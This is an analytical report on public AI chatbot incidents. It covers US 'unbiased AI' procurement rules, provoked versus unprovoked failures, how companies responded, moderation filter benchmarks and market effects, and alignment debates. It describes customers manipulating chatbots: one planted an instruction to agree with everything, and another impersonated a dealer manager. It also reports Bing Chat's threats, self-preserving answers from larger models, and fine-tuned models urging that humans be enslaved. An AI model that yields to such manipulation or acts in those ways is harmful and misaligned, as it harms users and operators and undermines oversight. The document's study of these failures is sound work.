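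The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) notes that the order treats concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as part of DEI, and describes the order as prohibiting AI models that incorporate them. That description is too broad, because the order covers federal purchases and states that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI. But a vendor that wants federal business has a reason to keep its model away from those subjects.

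Progressives also used the administration's standard against Grok. In August 2025 the advocacy group Public Citizen and its allies asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, arguing that it was not neutral.

### What the guidance requires

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, summary documentation of the model, guidance for users, and a way to report bad output. For riskier uses, agencies can also ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It expires after two years unless the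 office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, drafted a stricter clause for AI contracts. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) notes that the March draft named DEI as a dogma and let the government suspend a system until the vendor fixed it. After industry objections, GSA published a new version in June. It dropped the reference to DEI, capped vendors' liability, and required written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

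The Department of Energy had already adopted its own clause in May. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contractors to ensure that default answers "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for bias and correct it at their own expense, and the department can withhold payment if they don't.

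This goes further than the order's rule for developers, which covers judgments they build in intentionally. A slant from the training data could breach the department's clause even if nobody intended it. Whether a model complies may depend on the test. Most companies' models would fail by Hall and his colleagues' ratings, while four of the six models in Anthropic's test scored at least 94%.

The Pentagon followed on 20 October 2026 with templates for its buyers and a reminder that compliance is mandatory, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Contractors have 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, warned that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly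 and that it could deter smaller contractors. Small firms often resell another company's model, and the Pentagon acknowledges in its guidance that vendors further from the developer have less information to hand over.

### The case for neutrality rules

Supporters can argue that the government is entitled to choose its own tools. Civil servants have to serve people of every party, and a chatbot that drafts their letters should do the same. A purchasing rule also lets companies sell other customers models with any political slant. Disclosure helps both sides, since a hidden instruction could favor either.

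### Free speech

Critics object on free-speech grounds that officials can use contracts to punish views they dislike. Developers usually sell much the same model to everyone, so a change made to keep a federal contract may also reach the public. Hall noted in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration's mandate didn't explain how to define or measure bias, or how to avoid sliding into government censorship.

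The objection is stronger against Missouri's letters than against the purchasing rules. Bailey, a law enforcement official, was questioning opinions about a sitting president that companies' chatbots had given the public. Jordan relied on the same principle in his letters, where he objected to possible pressure on AI companies from a Democratic administration.

### The missing baseline

The other main objection is that neutrality has no fixed reference point. Earlier studies cited in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found that Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, leans modestly to the right of Wikipedia, but that both mostly frame subjects in a left-leaning way. Whether Grokipedia is slanted left or right therefore depends on the comparison. The midpoint between two parties also moves when either party changes its position. Hall adds that a neutral answer can favor the status quo. In a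 state with the death penalty, a reply that there is no consensus gives a reader no reason to change the law.

Neutrality can also conflict with truth-seeking. If supporters of one party more often believe a false claim, an accurate answer disadvantages their viewpoint. Progressives worry that vendors will soften well-supported findings about discrimination to avoid disputes. Conservatives answer that developers have presented contested values as settled fact, and that Google put ideology ahead of accuracy in Gemini's images.

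Both worries are reasonable, and they call for different tests. Graders can check factual answers against evidence, regardless of which side the answers favor, and use paired prompts for questions about values. The Energy Department's clause requires both accuracy and neutrality toward "any" viewpoint but does not specify which takes priority when they conflict, leaving that decision to contracting officers and vendors.

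## Provoked and unprovoked output

Users can contribute to a chatbot's insults, threats and absurd promises, just as the wording of their questions contributes to its political slant. After an incident, the operator and its critics often argue about how much the user contributed. They usually call the output either provoked, meaning somebody set out to obtain it, or unprovoked, meaning it appeared in ordinary use. Neither label fits well for two customer service chatbots that embarrassed their owners within about a month of each other.

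### The dollar car and the swearing delivery bot

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a dealer whose chat window was labeled "powered by ChatGPT". To see how general the chatbot was, White asked it to write a computer program, and it did, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). He posted screenshots, someone copied them to X, and other people started experimenting with the chatbot.

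One of them, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. He then got it to accept $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV. The agreement was not binding. Another user posed as a manager at the dealership and lowered the price of a smaller car from $18,633 to $17,300, with a weekend at a luxury resort included, The Decoder reported. Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, noticed unusual traffic and shut the chatbot down on that dealer's site.

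Tuning makes a model tend to put the operator's instructions ahead of the customer's messages, but a customer who claims to be the manager can still override those instructions. A safer design takes prices from a database that only logged-in staff can change. The chatbot might still type "one dollar", but no order would go through at that price.

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, asked the delivery firm DPD's chatbot about a missing parcel. He said in an interview quoted by Barrhead News that it could not find the parcel, pass him to a person or give him the call centre's number. Frustrated, he decided to find out what it could do.

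The delivery firm DPD's chatbot told a customer a joke. When he asked for a poem, it wrote one about a useless chatbot named DPD whose closure delights the customers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*). When he asked it to be "over the top in your hatred", it called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. It also swore when he asked it to, after saying that it was not allowed to.

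Beauchamp's post drew 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and disabled the AI part of the chat. In its statement, DPD did not say what the update had changed. Beauchamp provoked the swearing, but he probably would not have done so if the chatbot had answered his ordinary question.

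### A scale of five steps

A scale describes chatbot misbehavior better than the labels "provoked" and "unprovoked" do. An output's place on the scale depends on how much of the bad content a reader could have predicted from the user's messages alone. The reader could predict all of it if a user dictated a slogan, and none of it if nobody had written to the bot.

| The user's part | Cases | Where the bad content came from |
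|---|---|---|
| Dictates the words | Tay's "repeat after me" tweets | The user |
| Tricks the system | The dollar Tahoe; Copilot as "SupremacyAGI" | A rule or character that the user planted |
| Probes, with leading questions or open requests | Sydney's "shadow self"; DPD's poem and swearing; Grok's choice of Hitler | The model, in a direction the user suggested |
| Makes an ordinary request | Tay on Ricky Gervais; Gemini's "please die"; Yuanbao's insults; Grok on "white genocide" and on Cindy Steinberg | The model, its instructions or the text around it |
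| Asks for nothing | Apple's false BBC alert; My AI's one-second story; Tay's replies to itself | The operator's software |

In response to an ordinary request, the chatbot of Virgin Money, a British bank, told off a customer for typing the word "virgin" (Hogg, 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'*). The bank apologized. The most likely cause is a filter for sexual words that had no exception for the bank's name.

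The tweets Tay composed itself are harder to place on the scale, because trolls were attacking the bot on the same day. The user who asked whether Ricky Gervais was an atheist did nothing to suggest Hitler, so that reply counts as a response to an ordinary request. If Tay had picked up the association from the trolls, they would have provoked a reply that someone else received. There is no clear example of this with Tay, but it can happen with Grok, whose context includes strangers' posts. The scale therefore covers only the behavior of the person who asked.

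A long conversation is easier to judge one reply at a time, because some replies may be provoked and others not. In his two hours with Bing Chat, Roose asked about a shadow self, and the fantasies about viruses and nuclear codes followed from that line of questioning, so they belong with probing. The declaration of love was not predictable from his questions, and the chatbot returned to it after he had changed the subject to rakes, so it is closer to a bad reply to an ordinary request.

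Grok's replies in July 2025 also belong on two steps. The background was bait from a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had called the children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). But the user who asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot was making an ordinary request. Grok's answer was also wrong. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods, and the account Grok tagged seemed to have nothing to do with the woman. The later question about which historical figure should "deal with this problem" was leading, so Grok's choice of Hitler belongs with probing.

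Although nobody had raised the subject of "white genocide", the table lists Grok's remarks about it with ordinary requests rather than on the last step, because each was a reply to someone who had asked Grok about baseball or a similar topic.

### When "users exploited it" is a good defence

Companies often respond to an incident by saying that users exploited or manipulated the product, as Microsoft did with Tay and Copilot and Musk did with Grok. This defence is strongest when the manipulation took real effort, an ordinary user would not get the same output by accident, and only the person responsible for the manipulation received it.

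Fullpath had a fairly good case by this standard. Its chief executive told Business Insider that people had spent hours trying to goad the chatbot, mostly without success, and that it had disclosed no confidential information. The reporter read some of the logs and confirmed that it had often refused to discuss anything but cars. The chief executive said normal shoppers ask about brake lights and service appointments.

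Refusing most attempts doesn't protect a chatbot from a crowd, though. If it resists 99% of attempts and people make 300, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. The defence also doesn't apply to the first failure. White asked an off-topic question, without planting an instruction or lying, and the chatbot answered, so its limits were loose before anyone attacked them.

The defence is weaker still because companies could foresee hostile users. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study, published fifteen years before Tay, that found people were domineering and rude toward chatbots. Miller and colleagues have argued since 2008 that ignorance of how a program will behave does not excuse the people who release it, and they extend the duty to whoever buys and deploys it, which would include a car dealer. By the end of 2023, after Tay and Sydney, any company deploying a public chatbot could expect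 people to play pranks on it and share whatever worked.

Blaming users for provoking a chatbot fails as a defence when many people get the bad result with little effort, as X users did when they asked Grok to undress women in photos. It also fails when the facts contradict it, as they contradicted Musk's claim that Grok had been too compliant in July. The historian Angus Johnston pointed out that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok made the first bigoted post in the thread and several users objected in vain, according to a TechCrunch report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If Grok had only been too compliant, it would have backed down when they objected. CBS News reported that Grok admitted its mistake about Steinberg several times but went on making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

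Musk later blamed "a system prompt regression that allowed people to manipulate Grok", as PC Gamer reported. This is a better account, since it includes the operator's error that made the manipulation possible. As one fix, xAI told Grok not to engage directly with users who seem to be manipulating or provoking it, according to The Decoder. That fix depends on the model recognizing manipulation, and it does nothing about a bad answer to an innocent question.

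The defence that users provoked the output may matter less than its popularity suggests, since intentional abuse accounted for only 15% of the publicized failures that Le Jeune and colleagues collected.

### Reporters and researchers as testers

Journalists have done much of the testing that operators should have done, as they did with Meta's chatbots, Snapchat's My AI and Grok's image limits. Companies reply, as Meta did, that such tests manufacture news. They are partly right, since the tests can't show how common bad replies are, and a journalist writing up a two-hour conversation will quote the strangest minutes. But a test that finds a failure is still informative if real users might send the same messages. A tester who writes "I am 13" is doing what a 13-year-old would do. A fraudster might well try Bakke's instruction to agree with everything, though a shopper would not.

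Long conversations are also a legitimate test. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for harmful chatbot behavior, cites research showing that most humanlike behavior, such as claims to have feelings, first appears after several turns. The benchmark includes 229 real conversations in which the first reply followed its rules but a later one broke them, which a test of only the first reply would have missed.

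The charge is stronger when coverage leads to more of the behavior it reports. White's screenshots drew the crowd to the dealer's site, and Grok 4 later drew on news about MechaHitler when giving its surname. A reporter can limit the distortion by publishing the whole transcript and saying how many attempts it took to get the quoted reply.

### Checking a screenshot

Anyone can change the text on a web page before taking a screenshot. A genuine screenshot can also mislead if it leaves out the earlier message in which the user told the chatbot what to write.

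An obvious way to check a reported reply is to repeat the request, but failing to reproduce the reply is only weak evidence that the report was false. The Autopian, a car website, tested Fullpath's chatbots about a day after the Chevrolet posts and found that the chatbots refused anything unrelated to cars. It could not tell whether the screenshots were fake or Fullpath had already fixed the fault. A rare reply may also not come up again in a few attempts.

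Asking a chatbot about its own past output can be misleading. In July 2025 Grok answered a question about Musk and Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. Gizmodo reported that when users asked about this, Grok replied that a screenshot of the answer was manipulated. A model normally has no record of what it wrote in another thread, so its denial is only a plausible-sounding reply to an accusation.

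Other sources give better evidence than a screenshot. The operator can confirm the exchange from its logs, as Fullpath did, and a reporter can ask to read them. A link to the conversation on the operator's own site, like the one to Gemini's "please die" transcript, is hard to fake and shows the earlier turns. A screen recording, like those of Yuanbao's insults, can be forged, but less easily than a still image. Le Jeune and colleagues accepted screenshots that were consistent with the chatbot and the reported failure, as well as cases confirmed by developers or reliable news organizations. They also required the exact conversation, or most of it, to be public. After reviewing more than 700 incidents, they kept 68 conversations.

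### Why the strange replies are the ones people see

On the morning of its launch, Tay asked an NPR reporter whether "Gluten Free" was a human religion. She found the conversation futile, according to Public Radio Tulsa (2016). Nobody would have had a reason to publish the exchange without the scandal that followed. By contrast, Bakke's post about the Tahoe drew more than 20 million views, Colombia One reported, while the refusals stayed in Fullpath's logs.

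Sharing can make bizarre replies look far more common than they are. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is bizarre, and users post one in 100 of the bizarre replies but only one in a million of the ordinary ones. About half of the replies the public sees will then be bizarre. Replies near the provoked end of the scale are shared more often, because people who set out to get a bad reply usually want to show it to someone, while a person who gets a wrong answer about a refund may not know that it is wrong.

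Samples of real conversations give a less dramatic picture, but the rates depend heavily on the sample and the detector. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looks for features of replies that could contribute to psychological harm. One of its detectors flagged 14.9% of replies in a specially selected set, but only 1.5% of 10,066 replies from WildChat, a large collection of ordinary conversations with OpenAI's models. Three other detectors flagged between 0.4% and 3.8% of the WildChat replies. WildChat's creators collected the conversations by offering people access to the models, and a filter had removed toxic ones, so this sample isn't fully typical either.

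In the field study *Safety Nudges* (2026), a model audited participants' chatbot conversations and flagged 43.2% of 3,171 replies in the first week and 43.9% of 3,503 in the second. That is nearly thirty times the 1.5% rate, more likely because the auditor counted much milder faults than because chatbots had become that much worse. Tests on difficult prompts also produce high rates. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 20.3% of test prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, and GPT-5.1 to 52%. Most conversations are about other subjects, so these figures don't measure how often chatbots give harmful replies overall.

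Users' own complaints are less sensational than the headlines. The categories of user-reported risk in *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) include inconsistent, invented and overconfident answers.

Selection also makes trends hard to interpret. More incidents in the news could mean worse chatbots, more users or more interested reporters. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how total harm can grow as use increases, even if each conversation becomes less harmful. If the rate of bad replies halves while use triples, the number of bad replies rises by half. Distinguishing a change in the rate from a change in use requires the total number of conversations, which operators have but rarely publish. The paper's estimated rates for conversations about suicide had to rely on OpenAI's own percentages and the assumption that users of every other platform behave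 like ChatGPT's.

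## How companies responded and what the incidents cost them

Operators rarely publish how often their chatbots misbehave, but they usually announce what they did about a scandal. The table compares seven kinds of fix, with one case of each.

| Repair | Case | Speed | Did the fault return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Tay, 2016 | 16 hours after launch | In another form: Microsoft put Tay back online by accident a week later, and it flooded its followers' feeds |
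| Feature pause | Gemini's images of people, 2024 | About three weeks after launch | Unclear: Google published no error rate when the feature came back six months later |
| Turn limit | Bing Chat, 2023 | Ten days after launch | Partly: its successor, Copilot, sent hostile replies a year later |
| Prompt edit | Grok's line about sources on Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Soon after users noticed the line | Yes: xAI reported another unauthorized edit in May |
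| Filter | Grok's edits of real people, January 2026 | 16 days after launch | Partly: reporters still obtained sexualized images weeks later |
| Deletion of posts | Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | The same day | Yes: days later Grok 4 gave its surname as "MechaHitler" |
| New launch rules | Google after the Gemini images, 2024 | Five days after the pause | A different fault: AI Overviews recommended eating rocks about three months later |

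The fastest responses were to switch a chatbot off, as Microsoft did with Tay, or delete its posts, as xAI did with Grok, because neither required knowing what had gone wrong. But the deleted posts survived in screenshots and jokes, which Grok 4 then found on the web. Rebuilding a chatbot took much longer, 21 months in the case of Scatter Lab's Lee Luda, which returned with a new way of writing replies.

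Restoring an earlier version is often the best option when a recent change caused the fault. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, and it already knew how that version behaved. Microsoft had no earlier public version of Tay to restore.

Whether a fault "returned" also depends on how broadly one defines it. The prompt line that xAI removed in February did not come back, but the company's control over prompt edits remained weak.

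Companies sometimes fix chatbots without announcing it. In February 2024 Musk shared a screenshot in which Gemini, asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, answered that it was "difficult to say". By the time Michigan Public published *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*, the chatbot answered that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had corrected one answer or the model's general tendency to avoid judgments. To find out, a tester would need to ask about other dictators and other harmless groups.

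Companies also respond by denying responsibility. *When AI Fails, What Works?* classifies this as "Avoidance & Denial", a category for companies that defend their position instead of changing the product. Meta responded this way when it described sexual role-play with teenage accounts as "hypothetical", although it later changed the product as well. The researchers had a language model search 9,705 news articles about AI incidents for responses, and it found some in 6,893, or 71%. The other 29% does not measure how many companies did nothing, because a reporter may publish before a company acts, and several articles can cover one incident.

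### What happened after 68 bad conversations

*RealHarm*, published by Le Jeune and colleagues in April 2025, covers only chatbots and includes 68 of the more than 700 incidents they reviewed. The operator made no operational change in 69% of these cases, patched the system in 19% and shut it down in 12%. These percentages fit counts of 47, 13 and 8, so the shutdown rate is based on only eight cases.

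The 69% probably overstates how many operators did nothing, because outsiders would miss a quiet correction like the one to Gemini's answer about Stalin. It may also reflect how minor many of the cases were. The researchers rated a case as low-severity if it caused no immediate disruption or damage to reputation.

Damage to reputation was by far the most common main harm. Legal liability was the main harm in a little over 10% of cases, and financial loss in only two. The researchers assigned each incident only its most serious harm, so a scandal that also cost money could still count as reputational. Negative coverage in major international media was one of their criteria for rating a case as severe.

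About a fifth of the reputational cases had severe consequences, and operators often took the system offline. The researchers' examples include Tay, Lee Luda, the DPD and Chevrolet dealer chatbots, and Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders. They also list AI Overviews, which Google restricted but did not take offline.

The most common problem was false or invented information, which appeared in more than a third of cases. Users deliberately disrupted the chatbot in roughly a tenth of cases, and those more often had medium or severe consequences. The researchers blamed the model for about three quarters of the cases.

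Le Jeune and colleagues work for Giskard AI, which sells testing of AI systems and so benefits if operators believe that failures are common and existing safeguards are weak. They published their data and code, so others can check their work. Their main source, the AI Incident Database, depends on media reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) acknowledge this weakness in *From Incidents to Insights*. Le Jeune and colleagues also warn against treating 68 conversations as a quantitative benchmark.

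### How many failures the filters caught

To test moderation software on these failures, Le Jeune and colleagues made a safe version of each conversation by keeping the user's messages and correcting the chatbot's replies. A good filter would flag all 68 originals and none of the 68 safe versions.

| System | Failures detected | Safe conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 76% | 51% |
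| LangChain Eval | 69% | 12% |
| Lakera | 56% | 49% |
| Granite Guardian | 50% | 25% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 49% | 1% |
| LlamaGuard with PromptGuard | 43% | 18% |
| Mistral Moderation | 43% | 28% |
| ShieldGemma | 35% | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 12% | 0% |
| Perspective | 10% | 0% |

The last column is the number of false alarms divided by 68, which measures the share of good conversations the filter would interrupt. The researchers' own "false positive rate" divides false alarms by all alarms, which measures the share of alarms an operator should ignore. For LLM Guard, their rate is 40% (35 of 87), compared with 51% in the table.

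None of the ten systems would have been enough on its own. LLM Guard caught three quarters of the failures but also flagged half of the safe conversations. OpenAI's and Perspective's filters raised no false alarms but missed about nine in ten failures. Their true false alarm rates are uncertain, since a filter that wrongly flags 4% of safe conversations would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 68 tested. The safe conversations also kept the users' provocative questions, so the filters might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary conversations.

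An abuse filter would have missed many of the failures. Meta's BlenderBot told a user that some governments considered the Dutch politician Maria Renske Schaake a terrorist. The sentence was polite, and a filter would need reliable information about Schaake to detect that it was false. Most of the filters also checked only single messages or the latest turn, so they could miss a problem that developed over a conversation.

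General-purpose language models did better as moderators. GPT-4o detected 90% of the failures and wrongly flagged 7% of the safe conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected 88% and wrongly flagged 4%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro detected 75% and wrongly flagged 3%. They had some advantages. The researchers gave them the study's own list of hazards and let them read whole conversations, and GPT-4o had drafted the safe replies, which people then edited. Running such a model on every reply costs more and slows the chatbot down.

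### Bard's telescope error

One of the two cases Le Jeune and colleagues classed as financial was Google's Bard, a chatbot the public could not yet use. Pichai (2023) introduced it on 6 February 2023 in *An important next step on our AI journey* and opened it to "trusted testers". In an advertisement, someone asked which discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard answered that the telescope "took the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system" (quoted in 9to5Google, *Google's Bard unveil contains a mistake, furthering negative investor sentiment*, 2023).

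The claim was wrong. According to NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010), the Very Large Telescope in Chile photographed a planet outside the solar system in 2004, 17 years before the Webb telescope launched. Astronomers argued for a year about what the red spot in the image was, until ESO's *Yes, it is the Image of an Exoplanet* (2005) confirmed that it was a planet. Fortune (2023) also made a mistake, writing that the Chilean telescope had discovered the first planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had been finding such planets by indirect methods since the 1990s.

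Reuters pointed out the error in Google's ad for Bard shortly before Google presented its plans for AI in search. Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value, according to Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after AI Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023). Trading volume was nearly three times its recent average.

Investors had other reasons to sell. Google's presentation did not explain how or when Bard would become part of search, whereas Microsoft had shown a working Bing with a chatbot the day before. Alphabet had also just reported a disappointing quarter. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, called the sell-off "ChatGPT driven" in the South China Morning Post's *Google’s ChatGPT rival Bard gives wrong answer in ad, sending shares diving*. Microsoft's shares rose around 3%, although its Bing demonstration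 had also contained errors that became news only later.

The error probably mattered mainly as evidence that Google was rushing to catch up with Microsoft and OpenAI. Attributing the whole $100 billion loss to one false sentence ignores everything else that happened that day. The shares had also risen 15% since New Year, so after falling 8% they were still up about 6% on the year.

### Separating one event from the rest

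Economists estimate the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They calculate an abnormal return, the part of a share's movement that the wider market doesn't explain:

*AR* = *R* − (α + β*Rₘ*)

Here *R* is the share's return, *Rₘ* is the return of a market index, and α and β describe how the share usually moves with that index. The method works best when a single surprise occurs on a day with little other news.

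Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that news about one AI company can also move its rivals' shares and distort the estimate. In Bard's case, suppose α is 0, β is 1, and Microsoft makes up a fifth of the index. If no other share in the index moves, Microsoft's 3% gain lifts the index by 0.6%, and Alphabet's 8% fall becomes an abnormal return of −8.6%. If Alphabet makes up a tenth of the index, its fall pulls the index down by 0.8% and hides part of the loss. Correcting for these effects would not separate Bard's error from Google's weak presentation the same morning.

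The fall in Alphabet's shares after the Gemini images is even harder to attribute. The shares dropped by about 4% on Monday 26 February 2024, but the images had been circulating for days and Google had paused the feature the previous Thursday, so an analyst would have to decide which day investors learned something new.

Studies of many incidents can average out some of this noise. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced firm value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy errors did the most damage, followed by problems with safety, privacy and fairness. Alphabet's larger fall after Bard's factual error fits that order, but two falls at one company are too few to confirm it. The sample covers AI services of all kinds,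 so it is better evidence that chatbot scandals reduce firm value than of how much they reduce it.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average abnormal loss, 21.04%, but the estimate deserves little weight because it comes from only five American firms. One firm's collapse could produce such an average. If four firms lost 5% each and the fifth lost 85%, the mean would be 21%.

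*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025, sorted into risk categories, to test whether investors earn extra returns for holding shares that are sensitive to news about AI risks. Only misinformation gave consistent results. After standard adjustments, the shares most sensitive to that news earned 0.49% to 0.57% more a month than the least sensitive, or roughly 6% to 7% a year. But heavy coverage of misinformation tended to signal more policy attention and clearer regulation, so the extra return doesn't measure what companies lose when a chatbot gives a false answer.

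### Lasting damage

Alphabet's shares ended 2023 above their price before the Bard advertisement, and by the end of April 2024 they were above their price before the Gemini pause. This recovery makes a permanent $100 billion loss from one false answer hard to believe, though the shares might have risen further without the scandals.

Usage figures are less helpful. Snapchat's users kept writing to My AI after testers posing as minors exposed the advice it gave them, but Snap had put the chatbot in everyone's chat list, so heavy use is weak evidence of trust. Grok's users requested millions of images around New Year 2026, six months after it praised Hitler, but many of them wanted the kind of output that caused the next scandal. A fair test would compare one product's users before and after an incident.

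Companies that merely use a chatbot can abandon it cheaply. *When AI Fails, What Works?* reports that Air Canada owed its customer a refund of only about US$482, plus legal costs, and then suspended its chatbot. The paper also claims that the case significantly weakened public trust in the brand, but it gives no survey or booking figures to support this.

xAI's defense contract is the most striking sign that a scandal need not cost a company business. On 14 July 2025, six days after Grok praised Hitler, xAI announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported. The General Services Administration had also added xAI to the schedule from which federal agencies buy, according to Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*.

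The award was less of a judgment on Grok than its timing suggests. The department also announced awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the same $200 million ceiling, which is a spending limit, not a payment. *Grok’s “MechaHitler” meltdown didn’t stop xAI from winning $200M military deal* notes that government awards typically take many months to finalize, so officials had probably chosen xAI before the posts appeared. They could still have delayed the announcement but did not.

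xAI was also not a typical supplier, since Musk had just spent months cutting federal contracts for the administration. In September Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the department about Grok's antisemitic posts and misinformation, and about xAI's access to sensitive government data (Warren's office, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, 2025). She also suggested that Musk might be benefiting improperly from his time in government. Musk's position may have protected xAI from consequences another supplier would have faced, but Google had no such connection and received a contract with the same ceiling 17 months after the Gemini images.

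## What the incidents show about alignment and AI risk

Few of these scandals did their companies lasting financial harm. AI safety researchers care about them because a company that can't predict whether its search assistant will threaten a student may not be able to predict how a far more capable system will behave. Skeptics answer that the chatbots were imitating text, had no lasting goals and did little damage, and that companies fixed them within days.

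### The argument over Bing Chat

In February 2023, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made an early case for concern in a forum post titled *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, which collected screenshots of the chatbot's threats and insults. He couldn't be certain that all were genuine, but he thought they shared quirks, such as heavy repetition, that would be hard for a person to fake.

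Hubinger was mainly surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have tuned the model, since ChatGPT had not failed in these ways. Microsoft had said that Bing Chat was more powerful than ChatGPT, and he also raised the "scary hypothesis" that failures in which a model seems to pursue its own aims might be harder to remove from larger models. He cited an earlier paper he had co-written. According to one reply to *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the larger models in that paper chose self-preserving answers about 60% of the time, while the smaller ones stayed near 50%, the rate expected by chance. Another reply pointed out that the paper also found large models to be sycophantic, which is a poor description of Sydney.

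A different reply suggested a simpler explanation, that Microsoft had hurriedly tuned a new OpenAI model on sample dialogues and skipped the training on human ratings that had made ChatGPT polite. The commenter later quoted a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses". The report doesn't establish which training Microsoft skipped. If the report is right, Bing Chat is strong evidence that a company will launch a product despite a warning, but only weak evidence that large models resist tuning. Another commenter blamed competition and quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

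The sharpest disagreement was over what the threats implied. One commenter argued that a model can write "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without any planning inside it, just as it can invent a citation. Hubinger replied that he had called the chatbot misaligned only because it did what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably didn't want, a standard that threats meet whether or not the model planned anything.

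Others thought the literal meaning could still matter. One thought real intent was unlikely but knew of no reliable way to tell an invented threat from a plan. Another pointed to systems that turn a model's written steps into a robot's movements. Such a system may carry out a violent instruction even if the model was only playing a character.

Someone proposed testing Bing Chat by telling it that seeing a certain actor's name would put the user's life in danger, and then provoking it. Another person tried this in about five conversations. The chatbot became annoyed, sometimes angry, and ended most of the conversations, but it never wrote the name. Five conversations can't settle much, but in them the chatbot was hostile without trying to harm the user.

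### Which cases fit which view

In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Karnofsky wrote that the chatbot was probably "acting out a kind of story it's seen before", posed no risk of global catastrophe, and might be easy to fix. But he found it disturbing that nobody could clearly explain its behavior. He wrote that developers can only speculate about why a model turned out polite or hostile.

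Gemini's images and GPT-4o's flattery support Karnofsky's concern, because Google and OpenAI made deliberate changes, tested them, and learned only after release how serious the side effects were. Competitive pressure is best documented for Bing Chat. In other cases, observers mostly infer it from how quickly companies launched.

The skeptics' view fits Copilot's "SupremacyAGI" persona and DPD's swearing chatbot, because users supplied the character or asked for the insults. It also fits most of Tay's copied tweets. Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 supports both sides. xAI lost control of its own instructions, but the posts stopped within a day, and nothing suggests that Grok was pursuing a goal.

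The harm was not always limited. Thongbue Wongbandue died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot, and Grok's edits humiliated real people for weeks. But these cases are weak evidence about whether developers can control their models, because Meta's rules allowed romantic role-play and xAI had built the editing feature. They are mainly failures of alignment in its broader sense.

### Emergent misalignment

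Laboratory experiments give a stronger reason to think that a small training mistake can change a chatbot's whole character. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 artificial programming tasks whose answers contained security holes. They first reported the results in 2025 and published them in *Nature* in January 2026. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

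Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. When a user complained about her husband, the model suggested having him killed, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026). The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment and also found it in a coding model from Alibaba. The 20% rate comes from questions that leave room for misbehavior, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, so it doesn't predict how often a model would misbehave in ordinary conversations.

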